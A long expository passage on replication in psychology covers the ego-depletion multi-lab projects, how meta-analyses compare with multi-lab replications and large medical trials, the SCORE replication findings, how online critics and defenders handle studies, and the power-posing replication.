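Hagger and Chatzisarantis, whose meta-analysis had supported the effect, organised the first multi-lab test. They and the participating teams published the results in 2016 as *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, with data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Participants saw words on a screen. The control group pressed a key whenever a word contained an "e". The depletion group did the same, but had to hold back if another vowel was next to the "e" or one letter away. Everyone then did a test of reactions to conflicting information.

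Discover Magazine reported an effect of 0.04 across the laboratories, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found significant depletion and one found a significant opposite effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, point out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a meaningful effect, so it would be hard to blame the result on sceptical experimenters.

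The second project used a different pair of tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word, which may spell another colour. In the antisaccade task, they must look away from something that flashes on a screen. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) had 1,775 people in 12 laboratories do the Stroop task and then the antisaccade task. They found a small but significant effect of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when they left out people who might have been answering at random.

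The third project had 3,531 participants. At 20 of the laboratories, participants spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a printed page. For the next eight minutes, the control group continued with the same task, while the depletion group had to follow a more complicated rule. Both groups then tried to trace geometric figures, most of which were impossible. At the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Both groups then guessed the answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

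The preregistered analysis gave an average effect of 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14). The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. People in the depletion group gave up on the tracing task only 27 seconds sooner, out of about 17 minutes. In the 1998 puzzle experiment, the gap was 11 minutes.

The exclusion rules removed 30 percent of the participants, far more than Vohs and colleagues had expected. When they analyzed all the participants, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

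Baumeister says in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that an editor told the team to feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one in an online supplement. But the failed analysis, which applied exclusions, was the one the team had preregistered, so it deserved to come first. The article's abstract also reports the 0.08 from the successful analysis.

A fourth dataset came from Many Labs 3, a project with another purpose. It gave students a series of unrelated tasks in random order, so some did a Stroop task before trying impossible anagrams and others did it afterwards. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2018) compared the two groups, 2,062 people in all, and found no difference in how long they persisted with the anagrams. The anagrams may have been a poor measure, though, since persistence hardly fell even late in the session.

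### Would luck have produced opposite findings?

Baumeister argues that luck can't explain the published findings that people perform worse after using willpower. If using willpower had no effect, he says, chance would have produced as many significant findings that people perform better afterwards. He counts hundreds of significant findings of worse performance and almost none of better performance.

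If researchers reported everything, tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce about as many significant results in one direction as in the other. Suppose 1,000 teams test such an effect. About 25 will get a significant result in the predicted direction and about 25 in the opposite direction. Another 475 or so will get results that lean the predicted way without reaching significance. If a third of those 475 teams try other outcome measures or drop participants whose data don't fit until the result is significant, there will be about 183 positive findings and still only 25 negative ones. A team that expects depletion has no reason to do the same for a result that leans the other way, and may not publish a significant result in that direction. Selective reporting can therefore easily explain why the findings are so one-sided.

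The number of positive studies is harder to explain. Friese and colleagues imagined a literature of 750 positive studies on an effect of exactly zero, in which researchers had used selective analysis to make half of the promising but non-significant results significant. About 189 of the 750 would then be due to chance and the other 561 to selective analysis. There should also be about 190 significant findings in the opposite direction, and about 6,800 studies without a published positive result. That last figure ranged from 4,450 to 12,970, depending on how much selective analysis they assumed.

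These numbers depend on guesses, as Friese and colleagues say, but thousands of missing experiments are a lot to assume. If the true effect were 0.1, the estimate of 6,800 would fall to about 3,500, and if it were 0.2, to about 2,100. Baumeister's argument gives fair reason to doubt that the effect is exactly zero. It does little to support an effect of 0.62, because a very small effect combined with selective reporting would also produce a large, one-sided literature.

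When researchers report every result, some go in the opposite direction. In the Vohs project, 21 laboratories had effects above zero, 13 had effects below it and two were at zero. If the true effect were 0.06, about 15 of the 36 laboratories would be expected to fall below zero by chance alone, compared with fewer than one if it were 0.62.

### Was the task too weak?

After the 2016 result, Baumeister and Vohs objected that the letter task gave people no habit to overcome. In the usual version, people first cross out every "e" until they do it automatically, and then get a harder rule. Baumeister also says that the organisers wanted something quick and computerised and rejected every procedure he suggested. He passed on a colleague's task without knowing anything about it, while he was grieving for his daughter. Friese and colleagues report that he had agreed to the protocol. Discover Magazine's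 *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubts that he and Vohs would have questioned the task if the results had been positive.

This objection to the 2016 protocol came late, but researchers had already suggested that the length of the task might matter. The 2010 meta-analysis had found that the effect varied with task length, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis named task length in 2016 as a possible moderator, a condition that changes the size of an effect. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, included a longer first task among the improvements they thought a proper test needed.

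However, Hagger and Chatzisarantis note that the 2016 tasks were about as long as those in many earlier experiments that found depletion. If the 2016 tasks were too short to deplete anyone, the tasks in many of the experiments that made the idea famous were probably too short as well, and the positive results of those experiments need another explanation.

Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, looked for weaknesses in the 2016 data. The depletion group reported hardly more fatigue than the control group (d = 0.07). Within the depletion group, people who said they had put in more effort did worse on the second task. Dang took this as evidence that people who had really exerted themselves were depleted.

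But nobody had randomly assigned people to make an effort. Those who found the first task hard may have done worse on the second because they were worse at such tasks in general. The two groups also performed about equally overall, so if the hard workers in the depletion group did worse than the control group, the rest of the depletion group must have done slightly better. A weak task would explain why those people showed no depletion, but not why they did better than the control group.

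The third project tested the habit explanation by restoring the first phase, on paper, with an experimenter present. The effect on figure tracing was 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. The writing task tested whether more effort would produce more depletion. Avoiding two common letters felt much harder than writing freely (d = 3.09), while the complicated "e" rule felt only moderately harder than the simple one (d = 0.46). But the effect of the writing task on the guessing questions was only 0.01.

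Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, reply that the guessing questions don't measure self-control. The scoring rewards typical answers rather than correct ones, and someone who irons a lot will find it easier to say how long a shirt takes. The complaint is reasonable, but experts on ego depletion had suggested the tasks and the laboratories had approved them to avoid such arguments afterwards. Englert and Bertrams also acknowledge that researchers don't agree on which tasks require self-control or how long people must do them. Until researchers agree, someone can object to the tasks in almost any failed replication.

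Junhua Dang, who had argued since 2016 that the tasks were too weak, then led a project with a much more demanding task. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), people did an antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes and then a go/no-go task, in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no detectable variation between samples. The data were more than 700 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

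The defence led to a new prediction that came true, which is the kind of success Lakatos asked for. But this doesn't show that length was the hidden moderator, because the 2025 project used a different pair of tasks as well as a longer session, and nobody randomly assigned people to a short or long version. Englert and Bertrams cite a study by Wanja Wolff and colleagues in which the length of the first task made no difference. A direct test would randomly assign people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task and compare how they did on the next one.

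### Differences between laboratories

A hidden moderator could also be a feature of the laboratories, such as the country, the students or the experimenter's manner. In *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) analysed 68 effects from 13 multi-lab projects, including the 2016 ego depletion study, to see how much such differences matter. For 48 of the 68 effects, results varied no more between laboratories than chance could explain.

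Heterogeneity was rarest where there was no effect on average. Among 22 effects whose average was not significantly different from zero, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was only 0.018. So when a multi-lab replication finds no overall effect, the effect is unlikely to be strong in some laboratories and reversed in others. The projects could still have missed small differences between laboratories, because they had on average only a 43 percent chance of detecting them. For ego depletion, the estimated heterogeneity was zero, but the interval for I² extended to 47 percent.

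These results count against explanations based on ordinary differences in people and places. They don't show whether a different task would work better, because every laboratory within each project used the same tasks and measures. If 23 laboratories all use a weak task, they will find consistent results near zero even if a stronger task would have worked.

The four ego depletion projects illustrate the difference.

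| Project | Year | People | First task | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 2016 | 2,141 | Letter rule on a screen | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues | 2021 | 1,775 | Stroop | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 2021 | 3,531 | Crossing out letters or restricted writing | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues | 2025 | 2,078 | Antisaccade for 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The first three projects got very similar results. Pooling them gives an effect of about 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12 and an I² of zero. Adding the 2025 project raises I² to about 90 percent. Results hardly differed between laboratories within each project, but the 2025 project got a very different result from the other three, most likely because of its procedure.

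### Depletion or fatigue?

Baumeister considers the question settled and calls ego depletion possibly the best replicated finding in social psychology, or at worst the second or third best. He cites hundreds of published successes, some successful preregistered studies, evidence from outside the laboratory, and a multi-lab record that he describes as two complete successes and two partial ones. He adds that very few studies have created a depleted state and then failed to find its effects.

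The hundreds of successes are weak evidence by themselves, given the signs of publication bias. One of the two complete successes appears to be the 2021 project, which found an effect of 0.10, a sixth of the 2010 average. The claim about genuine failures depends on how one decides that people are depleted. In the Vohs project, the depletion group reported much more effort and frustration and somewhat more fatigue than the control group, but performed about as well.

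Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once studied ego depletion and co-wrote the Friese article, agrees that the 2025 result is about as convincing as psychology gets. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for more than a century. According to the original theory, a few minutes of resisting a cookie could drain a special resource. Fatigue usually takes much longer to develop, and according to the leading theories, it makes people less willing to make an effort, not unable to.

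Inzlicht also denies that the new result shows the older studies were right. Most of the thousand or so earlier studies used short tasks, and he thinks researchers need to test their claims again from scratch. He estimates that a study using the 2025 method would need about 320 people. A study would need about 6,400 to reliably detect an effect of 0.07.

The two are closer than their titles suggest. Baumeister calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue, and he revised the theory after finding that depleted people could still perform well for a good enough reward. He now says that people save their remaining energy before it runs out, which is hard to tell apart from being less willing to spend it. Both men also cite a study of more than 4,000 hospital caregivers, in which hand washing fell by almost nine percentage points from the start to the end of a shift. The cause could be depletion, fatigue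 or something else that changes over a working day.

Researchers still disagree about whether self-control has a supply of its own. To find out, they would have to compare people who had spent 40 minutes restraining themselves with people who had done equally tiring work that needed little restraint. If both groups did equally badly afterwards, a separate supply would not be needed to explain the result. In the Vohs project, the depletion group reported no less motivation than the control group. This might have counted against Inzlicht's account if the depletion group had clearly performed worse.

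The evidence supports the claim that half an hour or more of demanding mental work makes people somewhat worse at a later task that needs self-control. With an effect of 0.33, about 63 percent of the tired group would do worse than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 percent if the work had no effect. For the shorter tasks, the figure would be about 53 percent. None of the four projects shows that willpower is a fuel that runs out. Someone who has just turned down a cookie has little reason to expect less self-control for the rest of the afternoon.

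## Which counts for more when meta-analyses and multi-lab replications disagree?

A multi-lab replication is usually better evidence than a meta-analysis of the size of an effect under one particular procedure, because its organisers report every result. But a meta-analysis may cover procedures and people that the replication left out, and the popular claim may be about those.

### Fifteen effects measured twice

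Large gaps like the one for ego depletion are common in psychology. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) identified 15 effects that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered multi-lab replication, including ego depletion and the pen-and-smile experiment. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect in 12 of the 15 cases, and on average its estimate was nearly three times as large. A 2019 draft by Kvarven and colleagues found about the same ratio across 17 effects, even though the meta-analyses included more than 370,000 participants in total.

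They also corrected the meta-analyses for publication bias with trim and fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model. They found that the corrected estimates were still considerably larger than the multi-lab ones and concluded that the corrections don't fully remove the bias.

In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) object that this conclusion assumes the gap comes from publication bias. If the older studies really produced larger effects, perhaps because their methods were better suited to the people they tested, a correction for publication bias could work perfectly and still leave a gap.

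Corrections have done better in experimental economics. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, corrected the original results of experiments that other researchers later repeated, and the corrected estimates tracked the replication results fairly well. They used the replications to estimate the strength of the bias, which a meta-analyst usually can't do, but they got a similar estimate from the original results alone. Each replication repeated one particular experiment, so differences in method were less likely to create a gap than in Kvarven's pairs.

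Lewis and colleagues also found that the meta-analyses were informative. Effects with larger meta-analytic estimates tended to have larger multi-lab estimates, with a correlation of 0.72 (0.32 to 0.90). The line that best fits the 15 pairs is:

multi-lab effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × meta-analytic effect

By this line, a meta-analytic effect of 0.80 predicts a multi-lab effect of 0.46, while 0.40 predicts only 0.14, and anything below about 0.23 predicts no effect in the expected direction. Dividing every meta-analytic effect by three would therefore shrink large effects too much and small ones too little. But the line is imprecise because it is based on only 15 pairs, and it can be badly wrong about a single effect. For ego depletion, the 2010 average of 0.62 predicts 0.32, but the 2016 project found 0.04.

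Comparing two averages can also exaggerate a conflict. If the true effects in a meta-analysis vary widely, a multi-lab project might have used a procedure that works less well than most. Lewis and colleagues estimated the spread of true effects in each meta-analysis, after allowing for chance error, and calculated what share of those effects were no larger than the multi-lab estimate. The median share was 20 percent, whereas 50 percent would put the multi-lab estimate in the middle of the range.

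A result in the bottom fifth would be unremarkable for any one effect. But if organisers were essentially picking procedures at random, their results would land in the top half as often as the bottom half, and the median across 15 effects would be as low as the 20th percentile less than once in 200 times. Lewis and colleagues agree that variation between studies explains only part of the gap.

### The worst case for publication bias

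They then asked how much of the gap, at most, publication bias could explain. Suppose researchers are five times as likely to publish a significant result in the predicted direction as any other result. An analyst who knew this could undo the bias by giving the other published results five times their usual weight. In the worst case the preference is infinitely strong, so the analyst ignores every significant result in the predicted direction and pools the rest.

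In the invented walking literature, the fixed-effect average of the five studies is 0.19. Only the largest study, with d = 0.05, is not significant. Giving it five times its usual weight lowers the average to 0.10. In the worst case, only that study counts, and the estimate is 0.05.

The method is designed to err on the low side. Even if the true effect were 0.30 and researchers published every study, studies of about 64 people would give a worst-case estimate of only 0.20, because the method excludes the studies in which chance raised the result.

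Lewis and colleagues could calculate worst-case estimates for 13 of the 15 effects. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. The worst-case estimate was still larger than the multi-lab estimate for eight of the 13 effects, and it stayed above zero for all but one. They concluded that publication bias, however severe, was unlikely to explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the multi-lab replications.

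This conclusion assumes that the published non-significant results are a fair sample of all the non-significant results that researchers obtained. Suppose instead that the true effect is zero and researchers publish non-significant results only when they lean in the predicted direction. In studies of 64 people, those results would average 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 that Lewis and colleagues found. That doesn't show that researchers did this, but it means a literature about a nonexistent effect could pass the test. One warning sign would be a shortage of results that lean the other way.

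Selective analysis causes a similar problem. A researcher who tries several outcomes and reports the best one may still miss significance, so the inflated result stays in the worst-case pool. In the reanalysis of ten multi-lab replications, picking the most favourable results raised the pooled averages even though most individual studies stayed non-significant.

The count of eight in 13 also doesn't account for margins of error, which may be wide because a worst-case estimate can rest on a single study. So Lewis and colleagues showed that one simple kind of publication bias probably can't explain the gap, but not that honest differences in method explain it.

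### Did the replications use weaker methods?

The 2022 paper's best evidence that small differences matter comes from an experiment on how social context affects the way people learn a new category. The original study found a very large effect, d = 1.49. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, repeated the experiment and got 0.17. A multi-lab project might have stopped there, but they ran four more replications, removing minor differences from the original, such as how much the examples of each category varied. In the last and closest version, the effect was 0.71.

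The last version's effect of 0.71 is more than four times the first replication's 0.17, and nothing in the theory had suggested that the details the team adjusted would matter. It is also less than half the original effect, so the original was probably inflated. This is only one case, though, and the team chose it as an illustration. Some of the rise may be luck, since people who keep adjusting an experiment will sometimes see a larger effect by chance. A new experiment that randomly assigned people to the first and last versions would show how much the details mattered.

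Lewis and colleagues also suggest that standard materials may work poorly in some places. In one of the 15 pairs, people imagined meeting a member of another social group, which is supposed to make them more willing to meet such people in real life. The original participants were non-Muslim British students who imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the multi-lab replication, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably varies across the nine countries involved. Researchers whose studies were included in the meta-analysis had chosen groups that suited their own location.

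This could well weaken an effect, but it can be tested. If it were the main problem, the replication should have worked better in places where Muslims were a more relevant group. In the earlier analysis of 68 multi-lab effects, results rarely varied much between laboratories when the average was near zero. However, comparing laboratories would not reveal a poor choice of materials that spoiled the experiment everywhere, just as it would not reveal a weak depletion task.

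Finally, they suggest that researchers are more careful with their own experiment than with a protocol someone sends them, and say they have seen this as participants in such projects. But they acknowledge that attempts to link experimenters' expertise to successful replication have failed. Greater commitment to an idea can also lead researchers to analyze their data more selectively.

### Two tests with babies

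Two of the 2022 authors, Mathur and Frank, later helped test these explanations on new cases. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the earlier literature to try to predict the results of two multi-lab projects with infants. The projects had already finished, but the lead author made the forecasts without seeing their results.

The first project tested whether babies prefer baby talk, the high-pitched speech adults use with infants, over ordinary adult speech. The second tested whether they prefer a character who helps another over one who hinders it. In an earlier meta-analysis, about two thirds of infants had chosen the kinder character, but in the multi-lab replication, 49.3 percent chose the helper.

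Li and colleagues fitted a selection model to each meta-analysis to estimate its publication bias. For their forecasts, they assumed that significant positive results were 4.7 times as likely to be published as others, a figure from a wider database of infant research, instead of using those estimates. They also tried adjusting for differences between the studies, such as the babies' ages.

| | Baby talk | Helpers |
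|---|---|---|
| Meta-analytic effect (d), uncorrected | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Excess over the multi-lab estimate, uncorrected | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Excess after correcting for publication bias | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Excess after also adjusting for study differences | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For baby talk, the assumed bias explains nearly the whole gap. The selection model for that meta-analysis had moved the estimate in the wrong direction, to 0.92. This suggests that some corrections fail because a single literature contains too little information about its own bias. The figure of 4.7 is also uncertain, since it comes from only a few meta-analyses.

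The close match may also be partly luck. The babies in the multi-lab project were about twice as old on average as those in the meta-analysis. More than half of the project's results came from babies listening to a language that wasn't their own, compared with 8 percent in the meta-analysis. Either difference might have changed the effect.

Neither publication bias of that strength nor the recorded differences between studies explains much of the disagreement over whether babies prefer helpers. The replication showed every baby a video with simple shapes, whereas most of the earlier results came from live shows, often with puppets. Forecasts that took the use of video and shapes into account were still too high, so the earlier studies offer little support for the idea that babies care about helpful puppets but not about helpful shapes on a screen.

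Meta-analysis and multi-lab replication agree that babies prefer baby talk, and the replication, run in 67 laboratories, found an effect size of 0.35. In *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024) therefore describe the evidence as consistent. But a meta-analysis can be right that an effect exists and still make it look about twice as large as it is.

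### Large trials in medicine

Doctors debated this question two decades before psychologists did. *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) compared meta-analyses with large trials that came out later. According to *The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis*, an editorial reposted in 2006, the study matched 12 trials of at least 1,000 people, from four leading journals, with 19 earlier meta-analyses, which gave 40 outcomes to compare. The trials and meta-analyses agreed only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

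Large trials don't always agree with each other either. Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000), in *Discrepancies among megatrials*, found 289 pairs of large trials that had tested the same treatment on the same outcome in the same kind of patient. The results did not differ significantly in 73 percent of pairs. That figure should have been about 95 percent if both trials in every pair had been estimating the same effect. It was also 73 percent among the trials in LeLorier's comparison. On this evidence, large trials agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with meta-analyses.

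Cappelleri and colleagues (1996), in *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, found that large trials were usually compatible with meta-analyses of smaller ones. They found plausible explanations for ten of 15 disagreements: patients at different levels of risk in five, differences in how researchers ran the trials in four, and publication bias in only one. Explanations are easy to find once a disagreement is known, so these counts are suggestive at best.

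The newest comparison uses much larger trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) identified 82 trials with more than 10,000 participants each and compared them with the smaller trials in the same meta-analyses. On the main outcomes, the ratio between the two sets of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04), so the results did not differ on average. Two of 35 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce.

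But many of those smaller trials came out after the huge one, when researchers already knew its result. Doctors deciding whether to trust a meta-analysis before the huge trial is published have only the earlier trials to go on. Those earlier trials favoured the treatment more than the huge trials did, with a ratio of 1.05 (1.01 to 1.10). This gap is small compared with psychology's threefold one, but it matters because the treatments' benefits are small too. A drug that really cuts the odds of a heart attack by 10 percent would have appeared to cut them by about 14 percent.

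Medicine has some advantages over psychology, because the smaller trials were often fairly large themselves and two trials of one drug have more in common than two experiments on self-control. The threefold ratio in psychology is therefore a poor guide to other fields.

### How much does one replication settle?

Most published claims never get a multi-lab test, and many are never replicated at all. The best evidence on single replications comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In one SCORE paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. They found that 49.3 percent of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. About 40 percent of the replications found no significant effect, and about 10 percent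 found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replications had a median power of 99.6 percent, but that was the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. If the true correlation were 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 would fail to reach significance about 35 percent of the time, even though the effect was real.

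The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Criteria can conflict, as an example based on the walking study shows. The original study found d = 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.44. Suppose a replication with 400 people finds 0.25, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

- The replication is significant in the same direction, so it succeeds by the usual criterion.
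- The replication's estimate is inside the original's interval, so it succeeds again.
- The original's estimate is outside the replication's interval, so it fails. This criterion gave the lowest rate in SCORE.
- Pooling the two studies gives a significant effect of 0.30, so it succeeds. This criterion gave the highest rate, partly because it counts the original study as evidence for itself.

If the replication had found 0.18 instead, it would have failed the usual criterion but still passed two others. A newspaper could report the first result as a success and the second as a failure, although the evidence is nearly the same.

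López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested these criteria on simulated data resembling SCORE's. With typical sample sizes, none was a reliable test of whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. López-Nicolás also combined the results of each real pair, using methods that allow for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. The hypothesis of no effect could be rejected in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

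So "half of the findings failed to replicate" doesn't mean that half of the effects were zero. For a typical claim, it is more reasonable to expect an effect much smaller than originally reported. But the combined figures rely on a correction for bias, and even a nonzero effect can be too small to matter.

A replication's result also depends on how its team analysed the data. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes another part of SCORE, in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, although 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Preregistration stops a team from choosing its analysis after seeing the results, but another reasonable plan might have given a different answer.

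Informed people can often predict which claims will fail to replicate. In SCORE, forecasts collected by two methods predicted replication outcomes with 76 and 78 percent accuracy on each method's best measure. A failed replication therefore leaves more doubt about whether the claim is false if most forecasters expected it to replicate than if they expected it to fail.

### How to weigh the two

The simplest response, adding the multi-lab result to the meta-analysis and recalculating, barely uses the new evidence. Suppose 100 studies of 64 people each find an average effect of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between true effects, and a multi-lab project with 2,500 people finds 0.05. A random-effects analysis that counts the project as one more study lowers the average only from 0.40 to 0.39. It treats the difference as ordinary variation between studies, although the 100 studies may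 have been selected for their results and the project was not.

The multi-lab result should outweigh the meta-analysis when its procedure fairly represents what the claim describes and there is evidence that the procedure worked as intended. Ideally, believers in the effect accepted the procedure beforehand, as Bem and others did for the precognition test. A reader should then take the effect size from the multi-lab project and treat the meta-analysis mainly as a record of what researchers published, especially if the older studies were small or the bias corrections give conflicting estimates.

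If defenders say the replication project used a weak procedure, a reader can look in the meta-analysis for studies that used a similar one. If those studies also found little, while studies with a stronger procedure found more, the defence gains support. If the studies with the weak procedure found large effects, as the published experiments with short self-control tasks did, the defence is weaker. Whatever inflated those results may also have inflated the results from stronger procedures, which therefore need a new test.

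The meta-analysis deserves more weight when the claim covers more than the multi-lab project tested. A project that used only the pen could not show whether other ways of smiling affect people's feelings, and the meta-analysis gave some reason to test them. A meta-analysis's average is also more trustworthy if it includes large studies, or results that nobody could filter, such as the complete records of the two nudge units. Even then, differences between procedures in old studies are often better treated as ideas to test than as conclusions. Li and colleagues recommend that multi-lab projects vary their procedures between sites, because a fully standard protocol can't show how far an effect generalises.

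Sometimes the two kinds of evidence agree but don't test the popular claim. Parents may hear that baby talk helps children learn to speak. The meta-analysis and the multi-lab project both measured how long babies looked while listening to baby talk and to ordinary adult speech. They are good evidence that babies prefer baby talk, but a baby could prefer it without learning any more words from it. To test whether it helps children learn to speak, researchers would have to track children's language over time, preferably after randomly encouraging some parents to use more baby talk.

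## How do online critics and defenders handle a claim with many papers behind it?

In online scientific disputes, both sides tend to quote the part of the literature that suits them. Critics often refute the best-known study and declare the whole claim false, while defenders answer a specific criticism by counting the papers on their side. Readers can end up misled even when every paper and every criticism is genuine.

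### Two lists about the minimum wage

In *Beware The Man Of One Study* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a drug with a slight benefit. If 26 teams test it honestly, perhaps 15 find the slight benefit, five find a large benefit, five find harm and one finds serious harm. The company selling the drug can then cite the five studies that found a large benefit, and an alternative medicine website can cite the six that found harm.

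Reading several studies doesn't help if somebody has picked them to support one side. Alexander wrote two sample paragraphs on whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, one in the style of a conservative website and the other in the style of a left-wing one, and either would convince a reader who had not seen the other. The conservative paragraph cites dozens of studies, two reviews of the research, a survey in which 73 percent of economists agree, and a letter from 500 economists. The left-wing paragraph cites more than fifty replications, two meta-analyses, a survey in which economists agree by four to one, and a letter from over 600 economists.

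Alexander advises readers to look for the other side's list of studies before trusting the one they were shown. On the minimum wage, he gave more weight to a funnel plot of the studies, which centred on an effect of about zero. The plot was lopsided, which he read as probable publication bias against that result. He took this as some evidence for the left-wing view, but thought the answer probably depends on the industry, the state of the economy and the size of the increase.

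His next Slate Star Codex essay, *Debunked and Well-Refuted*, is about people who do mention the opposing studies, but only to call them debunked. In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger reported that a higher minimum wage had not hurt employment in New Jersey restaurants. David Neumark and William Wascher re-examined the question with different data and found that it had hurt employment. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with an analysis that supported their original result. Alexander found conservative websites saying that Neumark and Wascher had debunked Card and Krueger, and left-wing websites saying the reverse.

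A published reply shows only that somebody disagrees. Alexander contrasts this with Andrew Wakefield's study linking a vaccine to autism. Other researchers repeatedly failed to replicate it, investigators found that Wakefield had falsified data, his co-authors withdrew their support, and the journal retracted the paper. When people call a paper debunked, it is worth checking whether anything like that happened or a rival just wrote a response.

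Critics can also stretch a sound criticism by treating one paper as typical. Reason's *A Flawed Minimum Wage Study* (2026) attacks a 2024 paper on jobs at large chain stores and says the paper's statistical mistakes are typical of research in prestigious journals. Even if Reason is right about every mistake, one paper chosen by a critic can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Which faults matter?

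Anyone who learns a little statistics can find something wrong with any paper. In *How Should We Critique Research?*, the essayist Gwern lists more than 40 possible faults, from small samples to missing data, and warns that people soon learn to use such a list against whatever they dislike. Gwern proposes judging a criticism by how likely it is to change a decision based on the research.

Suppose a student is deciding whether to walk for ten minutes before studying. One critic objects that a study of walking used the wrong formula, but correcting it lowers the effect from 0.30 to 0.28, so the student should still walk. Another critic points out that only the walkers took the test in a quiet room. The quiet room could account for the whole effect, so the study doesn't give the student a good reason to walk.

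A familiar, tedious objection can still be decisive. Gwern notes that someone who complained about small samples in every discussion of candidate genes would have been very annoying but completely right. The samples in those studies were far too small to detect effects of any plausible size.

Some critics focus on a study's author and journal instead of its research. In 2025 the founders of Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, criticised a study that linked childhood vaccines to neurodevelopmental disorders. The oncologist Loren Mell objected in a guest post on their site, *If you're going to critique science, be scientific about it*. By Mell's account, they had discussed the first author's lack of an academic job, the journal's poor standing and its editors' reputations, but had found no fault in the study's methods. Mell did not defend the study's claim, and wrote that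 the balance of evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism.

A commenter under the post then pointed out a specific fault. The study acknowledged that children from poorer and less educated families get fewer vaccines. Those children are also less likely to be diagnosed with autism, because their families have less access to doctors. Vaccinated children would therefore have more diagnoses even if vaccines had no effect, and the study did not allow for this. That criticism passes Gwern's test, at least for autism. A journal's reputation can help readers decide whether a paper is worth reading, but it can't show what is wrong with the result.

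### Power posing

Power posing means holding an expansive posture, such as standing with hands on hips and feet apart, to become more confident or powerful. In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) told 42 people that the study was about where to place heart-monitor electrodes. They put about half the people in two expansive poses and the rest in two cramped ones, for a minute each. The people in expansive poses said they felt more powerful. Their testosterone rose and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell, while the other group showed the opposite pattern. In the expansive group, 86 percent were willing to bet $2 on a roll of a die for an even chance of $4, compared with 60 percent in the other group.

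The paper suggested that posing might help people in job interviews and, over time, improve their health. Amy Cuddy presented the idea in a 2012 TED talk. According to Fortune (2016), she promised that expansive postures could "significantly change the way your life unfolds", and the talk drew tens of millions of views.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) reported a similar experiment with 200 people. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter did not know who was holding which pose. People in expansive poses again said they felt more powerful (d = 0.34), but they took no more risks, and their hormone levels did not differ significantly from the other group's. On the blog Data Colada, Simmons and Simonsohn (2015) warned that a failed replication doesn't necessarily mean the original was a false positive, then checked how precise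 the new result was. By their calculation, it ruled out any increase in risk-taking larger than 0.06. A study the size of the original would have had less than a 6 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

A reviewer of the replication suggested that it might have failed because holding each pose for three minutes made people uncomfortable, or because the effect needed a cover story. Ranehill and colleagues answered that earlier studies had found effects with similarly long poses and had told participants about as much about the purpose. Alexander calls applying a standard only to results one dislikes an "isolated demand for rigor". The reviewer's ideas were worth testing, but if three minutes is too long, the earlier successes with long poses need another explanation.

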